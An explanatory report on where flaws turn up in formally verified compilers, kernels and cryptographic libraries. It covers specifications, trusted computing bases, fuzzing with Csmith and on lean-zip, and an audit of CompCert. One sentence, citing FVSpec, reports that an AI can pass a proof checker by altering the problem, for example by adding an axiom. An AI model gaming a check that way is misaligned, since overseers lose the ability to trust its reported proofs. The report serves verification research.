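# Where flaws turn up in formally verified compilers, kernels and cryptographic libraries

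## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it takes on trust

Formal verification means proving, with a program that checks each step, that code meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Most software teams rely on testing instead, because proofs have long been slow and expensive to write, but some verified systems are in practical use. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems (Extended Version)* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes about thirty of them, including compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, and software for an airport shuttle and a nuclear power station.

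People have found flaws in verified systems. Some crash the program, some leak secrets, and a few have led a verified compiler to turn correct source code into wrong machine code. A product can have both a valid proof and a real flaw because the proof concerns a mathematical description of part of the product, under stated conditions. Understanding such a flaw requires knowing which part had the proof and what the people who wrote it took on trust.

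### The parts of a proof

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the code should do. For a single function, it often consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the result. Huang and colleagues give the example of a square-root routine. Its precondition is that the input x is at least 0, and its postcondition is that the result r is not negative and r² differs from x by no more than a tolerance the caller chooses. The implementation is the code that computes r, by whatever method. A proof of functional correctness shows that the code computes exactly what its specification says, but it guarantees nothing for inputs that violate the precondition, such as −1.

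Larger systems need richer specifications. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues specify an operating-system kernel as an abstract machine that moves from state to state. In this specification, the scheduler may pick any program thread that is ready to run, while the C code picks one by priority. The proof relates the states of the two levels. If the C code is in state s, which corresponds to the abstract state σ, and takes a step to s′, the prover has to show that some abstract step leads from σ to a state σ′ that corresponds to s′. Applying this result to each step in turn shows that every run of the C code matches a run the specification allows, which computer scientists call refinement.

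The proof is about a mathematical model of the programming language, the processor and their surroundings, not a physical machine. In Klein and colleagues' model of C, memory is a function from addresses to bytes. They model a user program as able to change the memory it can access in any way, so the proof covers malicious and buggy programs as well as harmless ones. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the project's list of what it takes on trust, gives a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory as an example of something outside the model. After such a flip, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

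The finished theorem has this form:

$$A \Rightarrow \forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))\bigr)$$

Here P is the precondition, Q the postcondition, f the code as modeled, and A the assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the code behaves as specified for every input that satisfies P. Some of the assumptions may appear in the formal statement. The rest, such as the assumption that the processor works as modeled, lie outside the logic.

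A proof covers every possible input, not just those someone thought to test. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with one line of C, `if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;`. Two tests, one with x=4 and y=2 and the other with x=8 and y=16, run the whole line and take both branches. But the code still divides by zero when x=0 and y=−1, and when x=−1 and y=0. Someone trying to prove that neither divisor is ever zero would get stuck on both cases. A tester might well think of them too in a line this short, but nobody can be sure of thinking of every such case in 10,000 lines.

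ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a function that builds decoding tables for the Zstandard compression format. The format's published standard includes three sample tables, which make good unit tests. The post also proves that, for any list of symbol probabilities, any table the function returns has the right size and every jump in it lands on a valid entry. It proves two further properties that a fast decoder depends on.

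Proofs about real systems are far too long for anyone to trust just by reading them. The proof for Klein and colleagues' kernel filled 200,000 lines. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects such proofs. In the best-known checkers, Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, a small part of the code makes the final decision. This part is usually called the kernel, but this report uses "the checker's core" to avoid confusion with operating-system kernels. In Rocq, proof-writing tools can search for a proof in any way, even by calling outside programs, because the core checks the complete proof they produce (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

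So it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. This has become important now that AI systems write proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that their kernel proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries. ImperialViolet reported in July 2026 that several language models could prove the table properties in about 20 minutes. The two jobs differ too much in size for these figures to show a rate of progress, but as proofs take less effort, more of the remaining work lies in what no checker can examine.

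The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running system. The verification boundary separates code that has a checked proof from code that people trust without one. *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the seL4 project's forum, says that each function in the kernel's C code either has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs as part of the kernel.

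### A small example: compress and decompress

Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude, a general-purpose AI, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance and proved theorems about the result, known as lean-zip. The main theorem concerns a pair of functions:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

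The theorem holds for every compression level ℓ and every sequence of bytes x shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. The size limit is a precondition, which de Moura calls an artifact of how the AI built the proof. A version that Lean (2026) presented in June replaces the fixed limit with a cap on the output size that the caller sets.

This is a strong statement. No file within the limit, however odd its contents, comes back damaged. But now let compress return its input unchanged, and let decompress do the same. Then decompress(compress(x, ℓ)) = x for every x, and the proof takes one line. Two functions that do nothing satisfy the theorem, because no part of it requires the output to be shorter than the input or to follow the zlib format. (lean-zip does compress. It also passed the original library's test suite, which a do-nothing pair would fail.)

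Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, a paper on the compression method used in zlib, discuss a cleverer version of the same trick. It wraps any unverified compressor and decompressor, bugs included, in a new pair. After compressing a file, the new compressor decompresses the result and compares it with the original. If they match, it stores the compressed data with a flag marking it as compressed. Otherwise it stores the original with the opposite flag. The new pair always returns the original data, without any proof about the old one. Senjak and Hofmann concede that this works if only one computer architecture matters, but they object that an archive may have to outlive every machine able to run the old decompressor, and its readers would then need a precise description of the format.

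They therefore specified which compressed streams represent which data, and proved both the compressor and the decompressor correct against that specification. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would fail it, since raw text is not in general a valid Deflate stream. But Deflate allows blocks that hold uncompressed data behind a short header, so a compressor that only added headers would also satisfy the stronger theorem without saving any space. To rule this out, the specification would need a requirement on output size.

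Simpler formats have the same gap. Run-length encoding replaces "aaaa" with the pair (a, 4). As *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) points out, the list (a, 3), (a, 1) also decodes to "aaaa", so requiring that decoding return the original does not determine the encoder's output. The specification must also require that no two neighbouring pairs share a character.

Another limit of lean-zip's round-trip theorem is that it covers decompress only on data that compress produced. This limit matters more for security because an attacker can send bytes that compress did not produce.

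The theorem about decompress does not cover the code that calls it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP archive has a header field giving the compressed length of each file inside, and the reader requested that much memory before loading the data and passing it to decompress. An attacker could therefore write a 156-byte archive whose length field claimed several exabytes. The memory request would fail and the program would crash before decompress ran, so the theorem would still hold. The crash was found by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures.

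### Six places where a flaw can sit

1. The proved code itself. A flaw here would be a violation of the code's own specification, within the model, on an input the specification covers. The checker ought to have rejected such code, so a finding of this kind would also point to a fault in the checker or to a false statement that the proof had taken for granted.

2. Unverified code around the proved code. The archive reader is one instance. Others are the thin layers that connect a verified library to a particular operating system or processor, which engineers often write by hand and leave without a proof.

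3. The specification. The code does what the specification requires, and the specification is wrong or too weak. Symbolic Software (2026) found a plain case in the specification of a cryptographic standard. A function that divides by 2^d needs the constant 2^(d−1) for correct rounding, and the specification had 1664, the right constant for the neighbouring function, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and an input of 0, the correct result is 0 and the mistaken formula gives 832. No checker can rule such errors out, since a specification has nothing above it to answer to. Senjak and Hofmann tried to keep theirs simple enough to check by eye, and an early version still mishandled some bit patterns that the Deflate standard forbids.

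4. The model of the language or hardware. The theorem holds in the model and the real machine does something else. The theorem for CompCert, a verified compiler, covers a program's input and output and whether it terminates, and leaves out how long it runs and how much memory it uses. Such omissions matter for side channels, which are ways for secrets to leak through time, power or shared hardware state instead of through a program's output. A model with no clock contains no timing leaks, whatever the processor does.

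5. The tools. A compiler may silently produce code that behaves differently from the source program, which is a miscompilation or wrong-code error. The runtime, the support code that every program in a language depends on, may be faulty, and the fuzzing test of lean-zip exposed a memory error in Lean's. The proof checker may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement.

6. A proof that someone admitted and nobody checked. Proof tools let their users postpone work by telling the tool to accept a statement as it stands. In Lean the word for this is `sorry`. An axiom does the same thing permanently, and a careless one is enough to wreck everything built on it. Monniaux and Boulmé show how in Coq: declare as an axiom that there is a natural number smaller than 0, and a contradiction follows, from which one can prove any statement whatever.

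The third place deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit 161 small programming problems in the CLEVER benchmark, each with a formal specification written by a person. The audit flagged 80 of the specifications as wrong, and CLEVER's developers reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Many specifications were too permissive, for instance allowing any output for inputs outside the expected range. These are exercises, and the makers of a deployed system read their specifications with far more care, but half is still a high share for functions that can be described in a few lines of English.

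Admitted proofs are much easier to find. ImperialViolet's author checked that no `sorry` remained, and the scoring program for CLEVER rejects any solution that contains one. Searching for `sorry` does not catch every way to avoid a proof, though. *FVSpec* (2026), which presents another set of Lean problems, warns that an AI can satisfy the checker's core by changing the problem, for example by adding an axiom.

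Some flaws fit two of the six descriptions. kirancodes.me attributes the archive crash both to unverified code and to a missing specification, and both explanations are fair. The simplest way to choose is to ask first whether any theorem had been proved about the faulty code. None had been proved about the archive reader, so its crash fits the second description. If someone had proved that the reader returns the right bytes, without specifying how much memory it may request, the same crash would fit the third.

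### CompCert, seL4 and HACL*

Much of the evidence about flaws in verified software comes from three systems.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France for safety-critical software. According to the CompCert manual, its theorem is that whenever the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour improves on one of the behaviours the source program allows. The theorem says "improves on" because the compiled code may do something sensible where the source program would have gone wrong. The proof, written in Rocq, covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations, but leaves out steps at both ends, such as assembling and linking.

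seL4 is the kernel that Klein and colleagues built at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. They finished the proof of functional correctness in 2009, using Isabelle. For some configurations, according to seL4's page on its proofs, the project has since extended the chain down to the binary code and up to security properties, such as preventing one application from changing another's data without permission.

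HACL* is a cryptographic library written in the language F* and translated into C. Mozilla worked with its developers to bring parts of it into Firefox. In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues prove that the code uses memory safely, matches specifications drawn from the published standards and follows a coding discipline that prevents certain timing leaks. They warn that these guarantees depend on a "large trusted computing base", because F* relies on an automatic solver for much of the reasoning and has no small core to recheck the result. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, traces the library's bugs to the specifications and, more often, to unverified C code.

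A defender has to remove every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and in ordinary software that flaw could be in any line. Klein and colleagues describe their proof as taking 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, which leaves an attacker to search for flaws in the assumptions and the specification. How much this helps the defender depends on how large those are in practice and how often they contain a flaw that an attacker can use.

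## Random testing of verified programs: CompCert and lean-zip

Fuzzing a verified program and tracing each failure to the part that caused it can show how much the proof leaves open to bugs. Researchers at the University of Utah did this to CompCert as part of a larger study of C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, their generator of random C programs, and the three years they spent using it on 11 compilers.

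### How Csmith works

Csmith generates random programs, so nobody knows in advance what they should print. Yang and colleagues therefore used differential testing. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler miscompiled the program, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

Comparing the outputs of different compilers works only if the test program has a single correct output, and many C programs do not. The C99 standard has 191 undefined behaviours, such as overflowing a signed integer or dereferencing a null pointer. A compiler may turn a program that does one of these into any code at all. The standard also has 52 unspecified behaviours, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. If a program depends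 on either kind of behaviour, two correct compilers can produce code that gives different outputs.

Csmith therefore builds each program piece by piece and checks every piece:

1. It creates some random data types.
2. It starts a function and picks the next piece of code, such as an assignment, a loop or a call, from a grammar for part of C. Yang and colleagues tuned the 80 probabilities behind these choices by hand.
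3. It fills the piece with variables and functions that already exist, or defines new ones.
4. It updates its record of where each pointer may point and which variables the code may read or write.
5. It runs safety checks, and throws the piece away if they fail.
6. At the end it adds a main function that runs the generated code and prints a checksum of the program's global variables, leaving out pointers.

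If changing the compiler changes the checksum, one of the compilers is at fault.

Csmith prevents infinite recursion by never generating recursive functions. Where arithmetic might overflow, the generated program calls a small function that checks for overflow first. Loops are harder, because a new line can make an earlier one unsafe. For example, the body of a loop might write a number through a pointer, and Csmith might then add a line further down that sets the pointer to null. The first pass through the loop would be safe, but the second would write through a null pointer. Whenever Csmith finishes a loop, it therefore analyses the whole program again and deletes lines from the end of the loop until the program is safe.

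Nobody has proved that these checks work, and they sometimes fail. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts a test in which Csmith's programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Frama-C also showed that some of the programs had undefined behaviour. A disagreement between compilers therefore needs a closer look, and Yang and colleagues examined the failing programs by hand before reporting a bug.

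"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers marked 25 of the bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. The programs that expose such bugs can be very short once cut down. For example, a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether a signed character holding 1 is greater than an unsigned character holding 255. The compiled code returned true.

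The bugs were mostly in code that the compilers' own tests already ran. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite raised line coverage of GCC only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The suite had lacked unusual combinations of features.

Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimizes a program before translating it for a particular processor. The most common cause was applying an optimization where it was not valid. LLVM, for example, has a rule for shortening a condition of the form "x equals c₁, or x is less than c₂". If c₁ is less than c₂, the first half is redundant. LLVM shortened `(x==0)||(x<-3)` to `x<-3` because it compared 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, and a 32-bit −3 read as an unsigned number is 4,294,967,293. For x=0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false.

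### What Csmith found in CompCert

The proof of an optimization in CompCert has to show that the optimization is valid wherever the compiler applies it, so a mistake like LLVM's would leave the proof unfinished. Csmith found no such mistakes in CompCert. It did find miscompilations elsewhere. One was in a function with an unsigned argument x and a single line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

In C, `1 && x` is 1 if both sides are nonzero and 0 otherwise. The result is a signed integer even though x is unsigned. The function compares −1 with this result, so it should always return 1, because −1 is less than both 0 and 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give that answer, because −1 converted to an unsigned integer is 4,294,967,295.

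This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which prepares the source code for the proved part of the compiler and had no proof at the time. The front end passed on the wrong comparison, and the proved part translated it faithfully. Of the six places where a flaw can occur, these bugs were all in the unverified code around the proved code.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. For functions with a lot of local data, the compiler produced instructions such as `stwu r1, -44432(r1)`, which reserves 44,432 bytes on the stack. The real instruction stores this number in 16 bits, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so the proof succeeded even though the instruction was invalid.

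CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the separate program that turns instructions into bits, would reject any number that did not fit. It did, so these two bugs produced an error message instead of a wrong program. But the proof did not cover the assembler, and one that simply kept the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into +21,104, making the compiled function move its stack pointer in the wrong direction.

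Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. These do not contradict CompCert's theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code.

The Utah group kept testing CompCert after its developers fixed the bugs. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time on it, and its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

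The developers corrected the faulty code, and partly because of the reports, CompCert's main developer also extended the proof to C's integer promotions, which convert small integer types to larger ones, and to other conversions that C performs automatically. Later releases verified more of the compiler. *CompCert v2.5* (2015), the release notes from AbsInt, which distributes the compiler, describes a verified type-checker that works out the type of each expression. Earlier versions had trusted types supplied by unverified code. According to AbsInt's *CompCert Release 22.04*, that version moved the handling of bit-fields, structure members only a few bits wide, from an unverified rewriting step into the proved part.

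Some of the front end is still unproved, and similar mistakes still turn up there. The release notes for AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) list a fix to `switch` statements, which compare one value with a series of cases. The compiler had not converted the cases to the type of the value, another of C's silent conversions. The same release corrected 64-bit ARM code that used addressing modes the processor does not support.

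### What a million clean runs show

John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, tested CompCert again when version 2.0 came out. He compiled a million random programs with it and with development versions of GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler. CompCert made no detectable mistake, and GCC miscompiled one program. A few weeks later he repeated the test with CompCert 2.1 and another million programs, this time with heavy use of inlining, an optimization that replaces a function call with the function's body. CompCert's creator, Xavier Leroy, had once told Regehr that inlining would be very hard to add because it changes the program's shape so much. None of the three compilers failed on the second million programs.

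CompCert, GCC and Clang all made no mistakes in Regehr's test, but only CompCert had optimization switched on. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in every million with optimization on, so the equal results understate the difference between them and CompCert.

Zero failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a compiler miscompiles a fraction p of the programs that Csmith generates. The chance that n independent programs all compile correctly is (1−p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

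$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a million programs the bound is 3 per million.

Yang and colleagues had measured comparable rates for other compilers by compiling a million programs with each version at five levels of optimization. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code for about 54 programs per million and LLVM 2.8 for about 2. If CompCert had GCC's rate, the probability of a clean run of a million programs would be about e⁻⁵⁴, which is practically zero. At LLVM's rate, it would be e⁻², or about 14%. One clean run is therefore good evidence that CompCert did better than GCC 4.5.0 on these programs, but weak evidence that it did better than LLVM 2.8.

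The six years of processor time were probably a stronger test, but Yang and colleagues do not say how many programs were tested in that time. If each program took ten seconds to generate, compile and compare, the total would be about 19 million, and the upper bound would be about 0.16 per million. This bound also assumes that the compiler did not change during testing, but its developers were changing it.

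All these rates depend on the mix of programs tested. LLVM 2.7, the release before 2.8, had miscompiled about 300 programs per million. LLVM's developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith reported, often within hours, so Csmith naturally found fewer and fewer. A compiler can handle one generator's programs with very few errors and still have many other bugs.

*A New Compiler Fuzzing Paper*, a blog post by one of Csmith's developers, discusses a rival generator that found new arithmetic bugs in GCC and LLVM after years of testing with Csmith, and lists 13 of them. Csmith wraps arithmetic in safety checks, so its tests contained few long, plain expressions. The rival generator worked out in advance which expressions were safe, so it could leave the checks out. The post argues that almost any new generator is likely to find bugs, because each one reflects many small choices, such as how large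 to make functions, and nobody knows beforehand which choices matter.

Testing still finds many bugs in GCC and LLVM. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from 72 hours of testing. These were crashes and similar failures of the compilers themselves, and only 48 came from programs that compile, so the figure is not comparable to the wrong-code rates above.

Small choices in the design of a test generator such as Csmith matter much less for CompCert's proved optimizations, because the theorem covers every program that meets its conditions, not just those Csmith tends to produce. The evidence that the unproved parts are correct covers only the kinds of programs tested.

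### Later tests of verified compilers

*Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (Zhang, Sun and Su, 2016) tested CompCert with variants of small existing programs, made by removing the variables and putting them back in every possible arrangement. Csmith instead generates large random programs, and it found the most crashes with programs of around 81 kilobytes.

One example is a short loop with six places where either of two variables, a and b, can go. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill the places, but swapping a and b everywhere gives the same program under different names, so only 32 need testing. The reduction is much greater for longer programs. On a set of programs from GCC's test suite, skipping such duplicates cut the number of variants from about 1.3 trillion to about 2 million.

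In about three weeks the method produced 29 crashes in CompCert. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed 25 by the time of the paper. Zhang and colleagues report no miscompilations in CompCert, but this is weaker evidence than Csmith's clean runs. Their method does not try to avoid undefined behaviour, so each suspicious output, unlike a crash, had to be checked, partly by hand and partly with CompCert's C interpreter. Even in GCC and Clang, only eight of the 217 bugs they found were miscompilations.

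The crashes are still informative, because a proof that all of CompCert's output is correct doesn't show how often the compiler fails to produce any. Leroy found Csmith useful for the same reason when he added 64-bit integers. The new types brought many extra cases, and Csmith's programs exposed several he had missed, on which the compiler stopped with an internal error.

Testing an AI-written verified compiler exposed a fault much like the PowerPC bug. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code wrote the compiler and its proofs in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Tests during development found that the compiler was storing values in register x18. The hardware allows this, but Apple's operating system for ARM processors reserves x18 for its own use. Rinard saw no obvious place in the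 hardware model for an operating system rule, and concluded that a proof could easily have missed the bug. He had the agent add an explicit check that keeps x18 and two other reserved registers out of compiled programs.

Two other bugs that Rinard describes were ordinary mistakes in the code generator. One overwrote a number that the next instruction still needed. The later proof would have exposed both, but testing found them sooner and with less work.

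*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) points out that once the proof is finished, looking for wrong output from Axon can reveal faults only in its unverified code, such as the parser that reads the source text. Each of Axon's optimizations produces a new version of the program and a certificate, which records why the new version is equivalent to the old one. A verified checker examines the certificate. If the checker rejects it, Axon discards the optimization and keeps the slower code, so a faulty optimization can leave the program slower but cannot make it incorrect. To find such faults, the testers still generate random programs, but they look for rejected certificates instead of wrong output.

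### The lean-zip test

In April 2026, a post on kirancodes.me described a fuzzing test of lean-zip. An AI agent ran the test, and AI had also written the library. The post's author gave Claude a copy of the code without its theorems, specifications and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was supposed to have no bugs and give up early. The author also removed the parts that called the original zlib library, which is written in C.

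Claude set up 16 fuzzers to test compression, decompression and archive extraction in several formats. They ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on attacks that had worked against zlib. Special builds of the program checked for memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array, including those that would not have caused a crash.

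Random testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Four inputs caused crashes, and the post describes two underlying bugs. The first is in the archive reader, which crashes when a length field specifies a size of several exabytes. The second is a more serious bug in Lean's runtime, triggered when the same field holds the largest possible value, 2⁶⁴−1.

To create an array of n bytes, the runtime, which is written in C++, asks for n+24 bytes of memory, the extra 24 being for a header. A 64-bit processor does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴:

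$$24 + (2^{64}-1) = 2^{64} + 23 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

So the runtime sets aside 23 bytes, which is too small even for the header. It then reads up to 2⁶⁴−1 bytes from the file into the array, and the data overwrite whatever follows the 23 bytes in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers have often used to take control of programs. The post does not demonstrate such an attack with this bug.

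lean-zip was not needed to trigger it. A Lean program of five lines was enough, and the bug was in every version of Lean up to that month. Lean's developers fixed it soon after the report. In lean-zip's case, comparing the length field with the actual size of the archive, as the standard `unzip` program does, would have stopped both bugs before any request for memory.

The proof did not rule out the overflow because its theorems are about Lean code as Lean defines it, where creating an array always gives one of the right size. The runtime is supposed to ensure this on a real machine. The overflow was a fault in the tools, the fifth of the six places where flaws turn up. It did not make Lean accept a false proof, as a bug in the checker's core could.

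Some readers objected to the post's title, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. They argued that it suggests the proof was wrong, while the post itself says that both bugs lay outside what the proof covered. One compared it to announcing that a test suite had shown there were no bugs, then finding one in a file the suite did not test. The author replied that users run the whole program, and that someone who loses money to a buffer overflow will not care that it was in the runtime, especially if the software was advertised as verified.

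The objection is right about what Lean proved. The post makes this less clear by counting the archive reader as verified code when it describes the setup, although it later says that the reader has no theorems. But a buyer would ask the same question as the author, who found that a 156-byte file could crash the program.

The 105 million clean runs of lean-zip's own code do not translate into a failure rate. Claude used the fuzzing program AFL++, which keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code and changes them further. This makes it better at finding bugs, but it also means the inputs are not independent random samples. The rule of three, which would put an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, therefore does not apply.

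It is also unclear how much credit the proofs deserve, because the fuzzing and lean-zip's main theorem mostly checked different things. The theorem is that decompressing data lean-zip has compressed returns the original. Lean is designed to prevent memory errors in all programs, with or without extra theorems. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed and credited Lean's type system. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes. The theorem rules out that error for data that lean-zip itself compressed.

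*Keel* (2026) compares a different verified program with an unverified one that does the same job. Linux lets users load small programs, known as BPF programs, into the running kernel, and Keel checks proofs about them. Its developers tested Keel and BCF's checker, which is unverified, on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung, leaked memory or set off the detectors for memory errors. The same test found five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which Keel's developers had found in no other way. Three of the five could make the checker read through a null pointer, and a 180-byte certificate was enough to trigger this.

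Keel's developers also used its proof to make the test more sensitive. If BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker was wrong or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification. They read each of these cases by hand. In their view, fuzzing adds nothing to the proof but tests its assumptions, in particular the assumption that the C code, compiled by an ordinary compiler and running in real memory, behaves as their model of C predicts. Keel's code behaved as predicted on the inputs they tested.

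### Faults that random testing misses

In 2011 Csmith's programs had no strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or memory allocated while the program runs, so the six years of processor time give no evidence about how CompCert handled them. Floating-point arithmetic is a serious omission when testing a compiler meant for safety-critical software, because control systems use it constantly. It is also hard to add to random tests. Sun, Le and Su used only integers in their tests for *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* because floating-point results are inexact, which makes it difficult to tell a compiler bug from a harmless difference in rounding.

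Voting misses a bug if every compiler makes the same mistake, because the outputs agree. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They attribute this to most bugs being in the optimizations, which work on an internal form of the program that differs from compiler to compiler. This is less reassuring for CompCert, whose miscompilations were in the front end. All C front ends implement the same English text, the C standard, and two teams could misread a passage in the same way.

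Sun and colleagues built Hermes, a tool that tests a compiler without a vote among several compilers. It runs a program, records the values of its variables at each point, and inserts code that should make no difference given those values. It then compares the original and modified versions on the same compiler. In one case, a variable a was always 0 at a certain point, so Hermes added a block there that would run only if a was negative. The block contained a read far outside an array, which was harmless because the block never ran. GCC moved the read out of the block, and the compiled program crashed. Hermes found 168 bugs in GCC and LLVM in 13 months. It can expose a mistake that all compilers share if the mistake affects only one of the two versions, but it would miss a misinterpretation of the standard that affects both in the same way.

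None of these methods would detect a side channel. Csmith's checksum does not depend on how long the program runs or what traces it leaves in the processor's cache. A compiler could turn constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets, into code that branches on a secret key, and every output would still match. CompCert's main theorem does not cover running time either, so this kind of leak could get past both the proof and the tests.

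## An audit of what CompCert's proof leaves out

Some compiler mistakes never show up in random tests because ordinary programs do not trigger them, but reading the compiler's code can uncover them. Monniaux and Boulmé, who had both worked on CompCert-KVX, a variant of CompCert for Kalray's processors, searched the system for every place where a mistake could lead to wrong code. They also drew on its change history, which records mistakes already fixed. Their 2022 audit covers the official releases, CompCert-KVX, and CompCert-SSA, a variant that adds optimizations.

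### From source text to a typed program

CompCert's theorem starts from a tree that represents the program, with a type attached to each expression. Several steps turn a text file into this tree, and only some of them have proofs:

1. A preprocessor pastes in header files and expands macros. It has no proof.
2. The lexer splits the text into tokens, and a "pre-parser" works out which names stand for types. C needs this because `t * x;` declares a pointer if t is a type and multiplies two numbers if t is a variable. Neither step has a proof.
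3. The parser builds a tree. A proof shows that it follows a formal grammar.
4. A step called elaboration simplifies the tree and adds the types. It has no proof.
5. A type-checker, which has a proof, checks the result.

The type-checker guarantees consistent types, but a mistake in elaboration can still produce a well-typed tree with the wrong meaning. One example in the audit is a program with a global array t of three characters. Its main function contains the line `char t[]={1,2,3,4}, s[sizeof(t)];`, which declares a local t of four characters and an array s of size `sizeof(t)`. Under the C standard, `sizeof(t)` refers to the local t, so s should hold four characters. CompCert used the global t and gave s room for only three.

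From the syntax tree onwards, the proof relies on CompCert's formal semantics of C, which assigns a meaning to each construct. The C standard is written in English, so nobody can prove that the semantics matches it. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of one remaining mismatch in version 3.10, which concerned bit-fields. To write to a bit-field, CompCert reads the whole machine word, changes a few bits and writes it back. If the program has not yet given the word a value, the semantics treats the whole result as undefined, including the bits just written. An optimization could then replace the field's value with anything and still have a valid proof, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

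Differences in semantics also make it harder to combine proofs. The audit quotes Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, on why compiling that kernel with CompCert would not give one continuous proof. The kernel's proofs are in Isabelle and CompCert's are in Coq, and nobody can be certain that both make the same assumptions about C. Heiser considers it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and then check the machine code against the source.

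### The code of the compiler itself

CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Coq's own programming language. A tool called the extractor strips out the proofs and translates the rest into OCaml, which the OCaml compiler then compiles. Both tools belong to the trusted computing base. OCaml cannot express some Coq types, so the extractor inserts casts that switch off OCaml's type checks, and a mistake there could in theory corrupt CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that made CompCert produce wrong code. They add that CompCert may be the extractor's only major user, so the extractor has had little testing elsewhere. But every CompCert run in the Csmith tests exercised extracted code.

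CompCert also contains OCaml functions that its developers wrote by hand. To call one from Coq, a developer declares it as an axiom, without a definition, and tells the extractor which OCaml code to use. Nothing checks that the code fits the axiom. Monniaux and Boulmé give a small example:

- Declare a function f on the natural numbers, with the axiom that f(x) ≥ 3 for every x.
- Define g(x) to be true when f(x) ≥ 1. Coq accepts a proof that g always returns true.
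- Tell the extractor to use an OCaml function for f that always returns 0.

In the extracted program, g(x) is false for every x. The axiom does not make Coq's logic contradictory, unlike an axiom asserting that a natural number is below 0. Many functions never return less than 3, but the OCaml function can.

CompCert's developers avoid this danger by declaring only the types of outside functions and no axioms about their behaviour. CompCert-SSA comes closer to it. Its source declares a natural number called fuel, which limits how long a search may run. Its developers supply an OCaml value that is its own successor, so the fuel never runs out, although Coq can prove that no natural number equals its own successor. In the extracted code, this value behaves like a very large number unless the code compares memory addresses, and Monniaux and Boulmé found no actual problem.

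Declaring only an OCaml function's type in Coq still assumes that the function always returns the same result for the same input, as Coq functions do. An OCaml function can break this assumption, for example by counting its own calls and returning 1, then 2. CompCert's register allocator, which decides which processor register holds each value, keeps a few global variables, so it might return different results for the same program. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it unlikely that CompCert would ever run the allocator twice and rely on getting the same result, but could not rule it out. Before AbsInt's *CompCert 3.11* (2022), building the compiler with two different versions of OCaml could lead to different register allocations, though both were correct.

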